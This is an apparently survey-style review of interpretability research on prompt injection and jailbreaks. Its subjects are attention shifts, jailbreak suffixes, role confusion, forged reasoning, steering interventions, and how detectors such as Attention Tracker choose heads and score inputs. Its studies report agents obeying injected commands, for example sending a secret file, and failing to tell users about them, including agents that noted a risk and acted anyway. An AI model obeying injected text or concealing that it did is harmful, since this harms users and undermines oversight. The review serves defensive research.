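For each attention head, Hung and colleagues added up the attention weights from the last token of the input, where the model produces the first word of its answer, to the original instruction. With ordinary text, certain heads in the early and middle layers gave the instruction a large share of their attention. When the text contained an injection, the same heads gave the instruction much less. Hung and colleagues also looked at individual tokens, averaging the weights over all the heads in each layer, and saw attention move from the original instruction to the injected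 one, which they call the distraction effect.

Only some attention heads show the effect, but they seem to be the same ones from one dataset to the next. In Qwen2, another small model, the heads with the largest drops were similar on two public benchmarks and on a set of sentences written by GPT-4. Hung and colleagues thought they could build a detector on the effect because of this consistency.

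These results compare inputs with and without an injection, so they concern whether an injection is present, not whether it succeeds. To relate the effect to attack success, Hung and colleagues grouped the attacks by strategy and summed the attention to the original instruction across all the model's attention heads. Strategies with higher success rates left less attention on the instruction.

This is suggestive, but it compares a handful of strategies rather than individual successes and failures. The strategies also differ in length, and the most elaborate one combines elements of the others, so the extra text alone could explain some of the drop. Hung and colleagues found that length had little effect, but they tested this on the few heads they had chosen for their detector, not on the total over all heads. Their inputs were also much simpler than an agent's. *Attention Tracker* used single-turn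 tasks, and *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes its own test of the method as the first in a realistic agentic setting.

### Attacks optimized for success

If attention matters to an injection's success, an automated search for effective attacks should tend to find text that attracts attention, even if the search ignores attention. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) found this in a version of Llama-3-8B with SecAlign, a defense that trains a model to ignore injected instructions. They ran a search against successive versions of the model saved during SecAlign training, then gave each resulting text to the fully trained model and measured the model's attention.

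Texts from the first few versions changed the final model's attention only mildly. With texts from roughly the 10th to the 50th training step, attention shifted quickly from the user's request to the injection, and it stayed fairly stable with later texts. The search kept the number of added tokens fixed, so length is unlikely to explain the shift. But the averages cover only attacks that eventually succeeded, so they show attention to the injection rising as the attacks improved, without a comparison to failed attacks. They also cover only attention heads that Yang and colleagues had selected, following Hung and colleagues, because those heads shift towards injections.

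*TopicAttack* (2025) measured the ratio of the model's attention on the injected instruction to its attention on the original one. Attack methods with a higher ratio had higher success rates, both with no defense and with two defenses that retrain the model. The study's own attack had the highest ratio in all three settings, but its designers wrote part of it specifically to hold the model's focus, so it is weaker evidence that successful injections capture attention. The attack also made the words of the injected instruction easier for the model to predict, which the study suggests contributed to its success. A more natural-looking instruction might attract more attention and also make the model more likely to follow it, without the first causing the second.

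The most detailed measurements come from jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Jailbreaks differ from injections in tool results because the user is the attacker. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied suffixes, machine-generated strings of mostly meaningless text that follow the request. They generated 1,200 suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and combined them with 741 harmful requests. The strongest suffixes worked on 20% to 60% of the requests, though each had been optimized for only one.

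Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much each suffix contributed to the output of the attention heads at the last token before the answer. They called this its dominance:

dominance = (y_suffix · y) / (y · y)

In this formula, y is the combined output of all the heads in a layer, and y_suffix is the part that came from the suffix. The dot is the same multiply-and-add operation that heads use to compare queries with keys. Suppose y is (4, 0), with (3, 1) coming from the suffix and (1, −1) from everything else. The suffix's dominance is (3 × 4 + 1 × 0) / 16, or 0.75, and everything else has the remaining 0.25. Unlike raw attention, dominance takes the values into account.

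The generated suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other kinds of suffix, including hand-written jailbreaks. Across 350 of them, dominance at layer 20 had a moderate rank correlation of 0.55 with the share of harmful requests on which the suffix worked, which leaves much of the difference between suffixes unexplained. Using the largest raw attention weights gave similar results.

The suffixes that worked most widely were still highly dominant on prompts that the model refused. A detector may therefore pick up a strong attention signal from an attack that the model has resisted.

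*IterInject* has the most relevant comparison for agents. Chen and colleagues ran AgentDojo attacks against Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from 2026, and selected 90 cases. The attack succeeded in 28, partly succeeded in 30 and failed in 32. They measured attention at the last token of the input, right after the tool result containing the injection. This attention was concentrated between layers 31 and 47, where a few heads attended much more to the injected text in successes than in failures.

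Chen and colleagues also used another language model to rewrite injections over several rounds, guided by whether the agent complied. The last version of an injection received more attention in those layers than the first. This measure sums the attention weights over all the injected tokens, so some of the increase could come from the rewritten text being longer.

### Attention as an explanation

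An attention-based detector can work even if attention doesn't cause compromise, as long as the two reliably occur together. But if injections can succeed without drawing the model's attention, attackers who know about the detector can evade it. Whether attention causes compromise therefore affects how long the detector would stay useful.

In 2019, language researchers argued about a similar question, whether a model's attention weights explain its output. Researchers commonly displayed the weights as explanations, for example by highlighting the words that supposedly made a model classify a film review as negative. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this in two ways. First, they compared the weights with other measures of importance, such as how much the prediction changed when they deleted a word. Those measures agreed well with each other but did not correlate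 strongly with the weights. Second, they shuffled the weights, or searched for very different ones, and found alternatives that left the prediction almost unchanged.

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that this did not rule out attention as an explanation, because a prediction can have more than one adequate explanation. A 2026 review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, reports that the field settled on treating attention as a partial signal that helps researchers form hypotheses, but that they need causal interventions to find out which patterns drive the output. The thought-anchor research fits this view, since attention correlated only weakly with a sentence's measured influence.

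For jailbreak suffixes, interventions support a causal role for attention. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and, in every layer, stopped the marker tokens just before the answer from attending to the suffix. Almost all of the attacks then failed. Masking attention to the suffix from other parts of the text only occasionally made them fail. For most suffixes, masking attention from the marker tokens still stopped over 60% of the attacks when the researchers began the model's answer with an agreeable phrase. This suggests that the suffix does more than make the model begin with such a phrase.

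They also copied the attention output at those marker tokens from successful jailbreaks into failed ones, in 300 pairs with the same harmful request, and most of the failures became successes. Finally, they weakened the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the marker tokens, cutting each to a tenth of its strength. This doesn't require knowing which text is the suffix. The jailbreak success rate fell from 60% to 9% in Gemma, 16% in a small Qwen model and 24% in Llama-3.1-8B, while scores on two general tests fell by at most 2.2 percentage points.

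These effects are large, but the suffixes were unusually dominant even compared with hand-written attacks. An injection in ordinary language may depend less on attention, or depend on it in different places.

### Blocking attention to an injection

Chen and colleagues ran a narrower version of the masking experiment on the 28 successful AgentDojo attacks. They blocked the last token's attention to the injected text in five layers between 31 and 47, then checked whether the model's next action still contained the malicious tool call. For comparison, they repeated this in seven earlier layers and in four later ones. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals, a standard choice for small counts.

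| Layers blocked | Attacks reversed (of 28) | Share reversed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers from 31 to 47 | 9 | 32% | 18% to 51% |
| Seven layers from 3 to 27 | 4 | 14% | 6% to 31% |
| Four layers from 51 to 63 | 3 | 11% | 4% to 27% |

They conclude that the injection takes effect in the middle layers. But the result for the middle layers differs from the early layers by five attacks and from the late layers by six. All three tests used the same 28 attacks, so the strength of the evidence depends on whether the same attacks reversed each time. McNemar's exact test, which is designed for paired results, compares two tests at a time and counts only the attacks that reversed in one but not the other.

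The p-value for the difference between middle and early layers is 0.06 if every attack that reversed in the early layers also reversed in the middle ones, and 0.27 if none did. The corresponding range for middle and late layers is 0.03 to 0.15. The experiment therefore gives reasonable evidence that blocking attention can stop some injections, but only weak evidence that the middle layers matter more than the early or late ones.

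The way the five layers were chosen and tested further weakens the second claim. Chen and colleagues chose the layers with the largest attention difference between successes and failures, then tested them on cases from the same evaluation. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), which examines experiments that disable single heads, recommends testing on data not used in the selection, with matched controls.

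Chen and colleagues also count an attack as reversed whenever the malicious call disappears, so an agent that was too disrupted to do anything would count the same as one that went back to the user's task. Blocking attention to an equally long piece of harmless text in the same layers would have helped to distinguish the two cases.

The 19 attacks that survived may still have depended on attention. The experiment blocked 5 of Qwen3.5-27B's 16 full-attention layers, but the model's 48 other layers, which combine information from earlier tokens by a different method, were still working. The last token could also have received the instruction indirectly, from tokens after the injection.

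### Raising and lowering attention

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues added a fixed number to the attention scores of the injected tokens in the same five layers. Because of softmax, adding b to a token's score multiplies its weight by e^b before rescaling. Adding −1 reversed 1 of the 28 successful attacks, −2 reversed 2, −5 reversed 6, and −10 reversed 10.

Adding −5 reversed six attacks, adding −10 reversed ten, and blocking attention completely reversed nine. These differences probably have little to do with the amount of attention, so they are weak evidence of a dose-response relationship, which would have been good evidence of a cause. Adding −5 already divides the attention weight before normalization by about 148, so injected text that had half of a head's attention would be left with less than 1%. Adding −10 removes most of what remains.

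They also increased attention to the injected text in the attacks that had failed or only partly succeeded.

| Added to the scores | Unscaled weight multiplied by | Failed attacks that then succeeded (of 32) | Partial cases that then succeeded (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2.7 | 5 (16%) | 1 (3%) |
| +2 | 7.4 | 7 (22%) | 2 (7%) |
| +5 | 148 | 8 (25%) | 7 (23%) |
| +10 | about 22,000 | 15 (47%) | 12 (40%) |

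The first row is the most interesting because a modest increase in attention turned five failures into successes. The increase in the last row would take an injection from 1% of a head's attention to more than 99%, but even that wasn't enough for 17 of the 32 failed attacks. An increase that large also puts the model in a state it would never reach in normal use, so the 15 successes are hard to interpret.

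Chen and colleagues interpret these results as a threshold effect, in which the injected text competes for attention and the model switches from refusing to complying once that text's share passes a critical level. They point out that the model's next-token predictions were confident in both successes and failures but much less confident in partial cases, which would, on this interpretation, lie near the threshold.

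If there were such a threshold, partial successes should be the easiest to turn into full successes. In the table, they became full successes less often than outright failures did at every strength, and the rate rose gradually with strength. The samples are small and partial successes may differ from failures in other ways, but the experiment provides little evidence for a threshold.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reached a similar result on jailbreaks. Adjusting the attention scores of selected heads, or scaling the heads' output, had weak and inconsistent effects on whether the model complied, even for heads whose complete removal clearly reduced compliance. The study concludes that coarse statistics about where attention goes do not explain why jailbreaks work, although particular heads do matter. This is in tension with Ben-Tov and colleagues' findings, but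 the two studies used different attacks, and a measure that works for extreme suffixes may fail for milder ones.

### Swapping internal states

Chen and colleagues' last intervention was activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. While the model processed either the first or last version of each injection, they replaced the state at the last token, in the same five layers, with the state from the other version. This changed the outcome in 1 of 28 cases in one direction and 2 of 28 in the other. They also found that the average internal states for successes and failures pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. They infer that rewriting an injection makes it more effective by redirecting attention, not by changing the model's representation of the input.

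The low counts may have a simpler explanation. In the full test, 165 attacks succeeded against this model, 134 of them with the original text. When the original text works, the first and last versions of the injection are the same, so swapping their states changes nothing. If many of the 28 pairs were like this, the experiment could hardly have shown an effect.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, got a very different result using pairs of AgentDojo runs chosen for their opposite outcomes. Both runs in a pair had the same user task and the same format of tool result, but Qwen2.5-7B followed the injection in one and resisted it in the other. The researchers swapped the state at the last token before the agent's next action, at layer 20 of 28.

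When resisted runs received the state from compromised runs, 65.4% of them ended in compromise. Swapping in a random state, or swapping at a different token, led to compromise in 6% to 8% of runs. Giving compromised runs the state from resisted runs lowered the injection's success rate to 15.2%. In this model, at least, much of what decides the outcome is present in a single token's state by layer 20, whatever attention does afterwards. The high average similarity that Chen and colleagues report doesn't contradict this, because two states can be nearly parallel and still differ in a way that changes the outcome.

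### Signals that are readable but not actionable

A full swap copies everything about the other run, so it can't show which information makes the difference. In their main experiments, Yu and colleagues study one candidate, a text's role, meaning whether it is an instruction to carry out or data to process. They test whether role can be read from the model's internal state and, separately, whether changing it there changes the model's behavior.

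To test whether a command's role can be read from a model's internal states, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, on those states. They wrote 1,440 prompts in which the same command appeared either as a request to execute or as part of a note to summarize, with or without quotation marks. In the hardest test, the link between role and quotation marks was reversed from the probe's training data, so a probe that relied on punctuation would fail. The probe's AUROC was 0.92 for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier given only surface features, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.51. The models evidently represent a command's role, not just its formatting.

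The next step was to edit that representation. Yu and colleagues averaged the states for instructions and for data, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction d in the model's internal space. They then took 100 pairs of requests, one needing a weather tool and the other a calculator. While the model processed the calculator request, they replaced only the part of its state h that lies along d with the same part of the weather request's state:

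h_new = h + [(h_weather − h) · d] d

As a control, they replaced everything except that part. The table shows how many of the 100 choices switched to the weather tool.

| Layer | Part along the role direction replaced | Everything else replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 12 and 16 | 0 at each layer | 0 at each layer |
| 18 | 82 | 4 |
| 20 | 96 | 6 |
| 22 | 98 | 7 |

A probe could read the role in early layers where this edit changed no choices. The edit had a strong effect only within a later range of layers. The gap in the paper's title refers to this difference.

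However, both requests in each pair are genuine user instructions, so they don't differ in role. It is therefore surprising that the role direction accounts for so much of the difference between the weather and arithmetic requests. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test shows the model is sensitive to that direction but does not isolate the effect of role.

Yu and colleagues' results on AgentDojo show the same thing more directly. Without any retraining, the role direction distinguished 96 compromised runs from 96 resisted ones with an AUROC of 0.84 at layer 24, so a detector could have used it. But editing the model along that direction in 240 other runs, using AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, left the attack success rate near its original 34.6%. Editing along a second direction, which they found by comparing compromised and resisted Slack runs, lowered the rate to 21.2%.

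The best place to read a signal can also differ from the best place to change it. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe did slightly better at the last token of the tool result (AUROC 0.86) than on the injected text (0.84), but editing the injected text stopped more attacks. Of 96 attacks, 80 succeeded with no edit, 43 after editing the last token of the tool result, and 29 after editing the injected text. Editing a random token still left 79 successful, so the drop did not come merely from disturbing the model.

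Edits that worked on one source of text also carried over poorly to others. An edit using a direction from simple tool outputs cut the success rate of attacks in such outputs from 85.2% to 15.4%, but barely affected attacks in Slack messages or in an agent's stored memory, even though the role remained readable in all three. A fixed edit did not help against an adaptive attack on Llama, which succeeded 26.3% of the time before the edit and 27.4% after.

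One of the failures may involve attention. In Qwen, editing a single token worked much worse at layer 24 than at layer 20, mainly in longer tasks. Among 44 runs with three or more steps, 17 attacks succeeded after an edit at layer 20, and 37 after the same edit at layer 24. Across all 96 runs, 52 attacks succeeded when one token was edited at layer 24, and 31 when the whole tool result was edited there. Between the two layers, attention to the markers around the tool result rose from 0.31 to 0.45. The model may have been drawing on the injected text again after the edit, through tokens that the edit hadn't changed. Yu and colleagues treat this only as a possibility because they did not test whether the edit would work with that attention blocked.

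## Can injected text steer the reasoning that follows?

Injected text can steer how an agent reasons and what it does next. One explanation is that models infer who wrote a piece of text partly from how it sounds. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) divides a model's input into five roles: the developer's system prompt, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning, its replies, and tool results. Developers intend each role to carry a different amount of authority. For example, an agent should use tool results as information but never follow them as commands. Role confusion happens when a model gives text the authority of the role it sounds like instead of the role it is in, such as when it obeys a tool result that reads like a user's request.

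### Role probes

To test this, Ye and colleagues trained probes on a model's internal states to measure which role the model assigns to a piece of text. Ordinary transcripts would be poor training data because everything inside the user's tags (the marker tokens around a role) also reads like something a user would write. A probe could score well by recognizing questions and requests, without learning anything about tags.

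So Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text and put each one inside the tags of all five roles in turn. The words are the same in every version, so the probe can only learn how the tags change the model's internal state. They added filler text where needed so that a passage's position wouldn't reveal its role. For each token, the probe estimates the probability of each role. They call the probability of the user role "Userness" and that of the reasoning role "CoTness", after "chain of thought".

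The researchers first tried the probes on a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness with the correct tags, 83% with all the tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags. In that last case, its Userness was only 2%. In a larger test on four open models, messages from real users kept 76% to 88% Userness after the researchers moved them into tool tags.

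Position was also a cue in gpt-oss-20b. Untagged text at the very start of the input scored close to 100% as system text, while a real system prompt that began 100 tokens later scored about 5%.

Ye and colleagues probably overstate their result when they conclude that, inside the model, sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being in it. The design removes the confound from the training data, but a probe that separates tags on web text may still respond to style in conversations, even if the model represents style and tags somewhat differently. The tags also made some difference, since moving user messages into tool tags lowered their Userness in gpt-oss-20b from 99.7% to 87.6%. Yu and colleagues' probe could identify a command's role even when its wording stayed the same.

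### Forged reasoning

Ye and colleagues also tested forged reasoning, text written to resemble a model's own reasoning but delivered in a user message or a tool result. In the first test, a jailbreak, they added forged reasoning to 313 harmful requests. The six models complied with at most 4% of the requests without the forged reasoning and 60% on average with it. The three GPT-5 models complied with between 17% and 52% when it was added.

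To separate the effects of style and argument, the researchers had another model rephrase each forgery, keeping its argument but removing the features typical of the target model's reasoning. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%. When they instead kept the style and made the justification absurd, the forgeries worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible justifications.

The probe readings changed along with the success rate. In gpt-oss-20b, the forged text averaged 79% CoTness, more than the model's real reasoning at 68%, and the rephrased text averaged 29%. Across all 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the band with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the highest. However, half of these attempts used the original forgeries and half used the rephrased ones, so much of the rise may just reflect the difference between the two groups.

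These tests are strong evidence that style affects success, but weaker evidence that it does so through role confusion, because rephrasing changed the style, the probe's reading and the outcome together. To show that the role representation matters, researchers would need to change it directly while keeping the text the same.

Forged reasoning also worked on agents. The researchers asked agents to summarize a web page containing a hidden command to send a secret file to an outside server. The command alone succeeded 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% of the time against the other models. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rates to between 56% and 70%. This test had no rephrased version, so the added argument could account for some of the increase.

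All six models came from OpenAI in 2025 (o4-mini, two gpt-oss models and three versions of GPT-5) and are now several generations old. Three open models from other companies, also from 2025, were at least as vulnerable in the jailbreak test, with success rates of 74% to 92%.

### Ordinary injections in agents

Most injections in tool results imitate a user's request, so Ye and colleagues tested whether Userness also predicts their success. They ran 1,000 trials in which gpt-oss-20b summarized a web page containing a command to send out a secret file. The command stayed the same, but the text around it varied, including whether that text attributed the command to the user. They measured Userness only on the command's tokens. The attack succeeded in 2% of trials in the band with the lowest Userness and 70% in the band with the highest.

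Userness still predicted success when Ye and colleagues used a logistic regression to control for the role the surrounding text claimed. They needed this control because text attributing a command to the user might be more persuasive whatever role the model assigns to the command. The coefficient for Userness was 6.01, with a standard error of 1.30. By this estimate, a rise of ten percentage points in Userness multiplies the odds of success by e^0.601, or about 1.8. This is good evidence that the probe measures something relevant to compromise, but it comes from one small model and one malicious command, and the surrounding text could still have affected success in ways the control doesn't capture.

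### Newer models

*I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston et al., 2026) tested forged reasoning on more recent open models. An agent had to summarize a business document that contained an injection, and the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the whole malicious task. They compared a conventional injection with text in the target model's reasoning style, with and without imitation reasoning tags. The table combines the results for the two malicious tasks.

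| Model | Own style, with tags | Own style, without tags | Conventional injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 46 of 100 | 9 of 100 | 0 of 200 |
| GLM-5.2 | 8 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 200 |

Forged reasoning still works on some 2026 models, but tags mattered more in these tests than in Ye and colleagues' results. Without tags, MiniMax-M2.5 followed the injection about a fifth as often. In a separate test where the user was the attacker, imitation tags raised the success rate from 3.8% to 13.4% on GLM-5.3-Flash but made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

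The two studies are compatible because they tested tags in different places. Ye and colleagues found that the real tags around a message often fail to override its style. Illendula and colleagues found that fake tags inside a document can reinforce its style. In both cases, the model relies on a cue that an outsider can forge. But the size of the effect depends on the model, so it is not a general rule that style overrides tags.

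The agents also told the user about the conventional injection more often than about the forged reasoning. They mentioned the conventional injection in 82% to 100% of runs, depending on the condition, but did not mention the forged reasoning in 22% to 100% of final responses. The two injections differed in content as well as style, so style may not be the only reason for the difference.

### What agents write before they comply

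If an injection works by steering an agent's reasoning, the effect might be visible in the reasoning trace. Korgul and colleagues published a selection of traces from TRAP, their benchmark of injections on copies of popular websites. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was collecting restaurant reviews when it encountered an injected request to accept some terms. It wrote that it had to click to see the full reviews, and clicked. In another, DeepSeek-R1 was looking for a deadline in an email and decided that an injected button would reveal the email's content.

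Both agents treated the injected step as part of the user's task, and neither wrote about abandoning that task. Their written reasoning doesn't quite show role confusion. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified the source of the instruction, writing that it needed to click a link "as instructed by the page", but followed it anyway. In a second run with the same setup, it called the link a distraction and ignored it.

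GPT-5 showed no reasoning in one compromised run, in which it scrolled through an email six times and then clicked the injected button. Korgul and colleagues suggest that wording in the injection may have suppressed the explanation. Companies also often hide a model's full reasoning from outside users, so GPT-5 may have reasoned without the researchers seeing it. In another task, GPT-5 ignored an injection without mentioning it, so readers can't tell whether an injection worked just because the model didn't mention it.

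These are hand-picked examples from 2025 models, without counts of how often each pattern occurred. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports some counts for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They cover 634 steps at which the agent had read an injection and a probe had detected this in its internal state. In 47.0% of these steps, the agent's reasoning recognized the risk but its next action did nothing to avoid it. In another 30.9%, the reasoning didn't discuss the risk. So an agent can register an injection internally, and even write about it, without changing what it does.

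A model can also adopt text that experimenters placed directly in its reasoning. In an example from *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 treated an inserted restriction as its own decision and did not disclose this in its answer. By contrast, the outside sentences that Macar and colleagues inserted barely affected a model's decision about blackmail.

### When the agent decides

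Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured how much of the outcome is settled when an agent reads an injection. They replayed AgentDojo runs up to that point, then let the agent continue several times from the same state. The outcome would be settled at reading if the agent always complied from some states and never from others, and would depend entirely on what came afterwards if it complied half the time from every state.

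They express this as a share of the variance in outcomes:

V = Var[p(s)] / [ȳ(1 − ȳ)]

Here p(s) is the compliance rate from state s, and ȳ is the overall rate. Suppose the agent complies 90% of the time from two of four states and 10% from the other two. The overall rate is 50%, so the denominator is 0.25. The variance of the four rates is 0.16, which makes V 0.64.

V fell from 0.91 to 0.62 when Qwen3-8B's reasoning was turned on, so more of the outcome depended on what happened after the agent read the injection. V does not isolate the injection's influence, because the states also differ in the user's task and the attacker's goal.

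For states where the outcome still varied, the researchers then cut the reasoning partway through and had the agent finish it several times from there. In the banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning accounted for 36% of the remaining variance, the first half for 55%, and the first 70% for 62%. Keeping the same opening made the same outcome more likely, so the reasoning seems to be part of how the agent decides, not just an explanation written afterward.

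The agent's early reasoning is a poor guide to whether it will comply with an injection. The agent discussed the injection early in most of the runs where it complied, but also in nearly half of those where it resisted. In one run, the first half of the reasoning never mentioned the injected request to change a password, yet the agent changed the password in that run and in all four continuations from the halfway point.

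More reasoning isn't always safer. It lowered the attack success rate from 42% to 32% for Qwen3-8B, but raised it from 62% to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 6% to 51% for a small Nvidia model. These models are all fairly old, and the direction of the effect may differ in newer ones.

No public study appears to have measured injected text as a thought anchor. Jia and colleagues come closest, but they cut the reasoning at fixed fractions and did not score individual sentences or the injection itself. In the standard method, the model rewrites one of its own sentences and continues from there. This doesn't transfer directly to an injection, because the model didn't write it. An agent may also restate an injected instruction in its reasoning, and either copy could then be enough to produce the action. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not fully handle outcomes with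 several sufficient causes.

### Lowering trust in tool results

A more direct test is to change how the model treats a tool result without changing the text. Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMI*, did this with a causal intervention on trust, by which they mean a model's willingness to rely on claims it can't check. They made 2,000 short conversations, each with two helpful replies. One reply relied on something the user had said, such as having completed a safety step, and the other did not. From these pairs they learned a direction v for each layer, and added a multiple of it to the model's internal state h:

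h_new = h + αv

A positive α makes the model rely more on the user's claims, and a negative α makes it rely less. None of the training conversations involved prompt injection.

Lasnier and colleagues then applied the directions to both user messages and tool results in AgentDojo. For Qwen3.5-27B, setting α to −2 lowered the attack success rate from 33.6% to 7.1%. The rate did not fall when they applied the directions only to user messages, so the protection came from changing how the model treated tool results.

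At α = −1, most of the six models tested lost little of their ability to do harmless tasks, but the losses were larger at −2. The main tests ran with Qwen's extended reasoning switched off, so it is unclear how much the method would help an agent that reasons first. The directions may also capture something besides trust, such as general doubt, although they were nearly at right angles to known directions for refusal and for flattering agreement.

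This result fits with role confusion, since a tool result that the model trusts less should have less authority. But trusting a source less is different from correctly identifying it. The agent in the Gemini trace, for example, identified the source correctly and still obeyed it.

The directions that Lasnier and colleagues used lowered the attack success rate, while the role direction that Yu and colleagues found by comparing internal states barely lowered it. Part of the reason may be that Lasnier and colleagues trained their directions to change the model's replies.

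### Role confusion and attention

Role confusion concerns how the model represents the injected text, and the attention account concerns how much later tokens draw on it, so both can be true. Role confusion could plausibly lead to the change in attention. An attention head computes each token's key from that token's internal state, so if an injected command's state resembles that of a user's request, heads that normally attend to the user's request may attend to the injection instead.

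The influence could also run the other way, because attention to nearby text in earlier layers helps determine the role a command seems to have. Both signals could also reflect a third factor, such as how well the injection fits the task.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), of the security company Operant AI, measured both signals on the same attacks, using a focus score for attention and a version of Ye and colleagues' role probes. They compared successful and failed attacks separately with the same 1,000 harmless inputs. The table gives the AUROC in each case.

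| Model and signal | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, attention | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, role | 0.822 | 0.631 |
| Gemma 4 26B, attention | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Gemma 4 26B, role | 0.802 | 0.757 |

Both signals were stronger for attacks that succeeded. Attention detected these attacks better, but that doesn't show it explains them better. Attention at the last token comes just before the response, so it might predict the outcome better even if role confusion had caused the shift. The role measure was also an adaptation that scored the input's resemblance to a system prompt, whereas Ye and colleagues' agent trials measured resemblance to a user's message. Of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, 234 were rewritten versions of failed ones, so successful and failed attacks may also differ in wording.

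Gupta and Tembey propose that injections work in two stages other than role and attention. The model first represents the injection as present or suspicious, and then may let it shape the response. Dong and colleagues' counts support this separation, since their agent often recognized a risk but took no precaution.

The intervention results don't show whether role or attention comes first either. On the same model and benchmark, Lasnier and colleagues' intervention had a larger effect than Chen and colleagues' blocking of attention. But it changed every layer across whole tool results and user messages, while the blocking affected a single token at five layers, so the difference doesn't show that representation matters more than attention. None of these studies changed the role a model assigned to an injection and then measured attention, or blocked attention and then measured the role. It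 is reasonable to interpret role and attention as two stages of one process, but the evidence so far mostly shows that the two signals accompany the same successful attacks.

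## How do attention-based detectors work?

Attention-based detectors use the attention weights that a model computes while it processes an input. These are available before the model writes anything, so the surrounding software can stop the model before it acts. The best-known detector, Attention Tracker, estimates whether an injection is present. AlignSentinel and BASIS, both from 2026, use similar measurements. AlignSentinel predicts whether an instruction in the input conflicts with the user's task, and BASIS predicts whether the model will follow an injection.

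### How Attention Tracker chooses its heads

Attention Tracker, by Hung and colleagues, detects injections using the distraction effect, the drop in attention to the original instruction when an injection is present. Only some attention heads show the effect, so a developer first has to find them. The developer does this once for each model, in four steps.

1. GPT-4 writes 30 harmless sentences. Each one becomes the data in an input whose instruction tells the model to say a particular word.
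2. The developer makes an attack version of each input by adding a simple injection that tells the model to say something else.
3. The model processes both versions. For each head, the developer adds up the attention weights from the last token of the input to the tokens of the instruction.
4. The developer keeps the heads whose totals are consistently lower in the attack versions.

A head passes the last step if

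(μ_N − kσ_N) − (μ_A + kσ_A) > 0

Here μ_N and σ_N are the mean and standard deviation of the head's totals on the harmless inputs, and μ_A and σ_A are the same for the attack versions. Hung and colleagues set k to 4, so the gap between the two means must exceed four times the sum of the standard deviations.

Suppose one head's average falls from 0.60 to 0.30, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04. The gap is 0.30 and the rule requires more than 0.28, so the head passes. Another head's average falls further, from 0.60 to 0.20, but the head fails because its values vary more. Its standard deviations are 0.08 and 0.06, so the rule requires a gap of more than 0.56, and the actual gap is 0.40.

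This is a strict test. If a head only just passed and its totals formed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between them would misclassify about 3 in 100,000 inputs of each kind. But this error rate applies only to inputs like the 30 sentences, which all come with the same simple kind of instruction. The rule also discards any head that attends more to the instruction during an attack, even if it does so consistently.

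### From attention weights to an alarm

To check a new input, the detector averages the selected heads' attention to the instruction to get a focus score, and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. This doesn't require an extra run of the model, but storing the attention weights uses more memory. In a test reported in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, peak memory for an input of 2,048 tokens rose from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes. Saving only the last token's weights could reduce this.

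The same study notes that the released code doesn't calculate the focus score as the published formula does. The published formula uses the raw attention on the instruction, A(I). The code uses the instruction's share of the attention on the instruction and the data, A(D), together:

focus score of one head = A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

The two versions differ because some of a head's attention goes to tokens in neither part, such as marker tokens. The table shows three made-up inputs.

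| Input | Attention on instruction | Attention on data | Attention elsewhere | Published formula | Released code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| With an injection | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Harmless, more attention on markers | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

With the code's version, a threshold of 0.5 classifies all three inputs correctly. With the published version, the third input scores almost the same as the attack, although the head still attends more to the instruction than to the data, by three to two. The share used in the code is therefore probably the better measure, though it can still fall just because the data is long.

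### Attention Tracker's original results

Hung and colleagues tested the detector on five open models from 2024 with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used two datasets of single-turn inputs, where the model reads one prompt and gives one answer without calling tools. The detector's AUROC was 0.99 or 1.00 on Open-Prompt-Injection, which combines simple text tasks with several kinds of injection, and 0.97 to 0.99 on a dataset from the company deepset. Two classifiers that use only the input text, not the model's internals, were less consistent. Meta's Prompt-Guard scored 0.97 on the first dataset and 0.75 on the second, while Protect AI's classifier scored 0.69 and 0.90.

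Choosing the right heads made a large difference. The table shows the results for Llama 3 on the deepset data.

| Selection rule | Number of heads used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (every head) | 1,024 | 0.821 |
| k = 1 | about 440 | 0.825 |
| k = 2 | about 110 | 0.906 |
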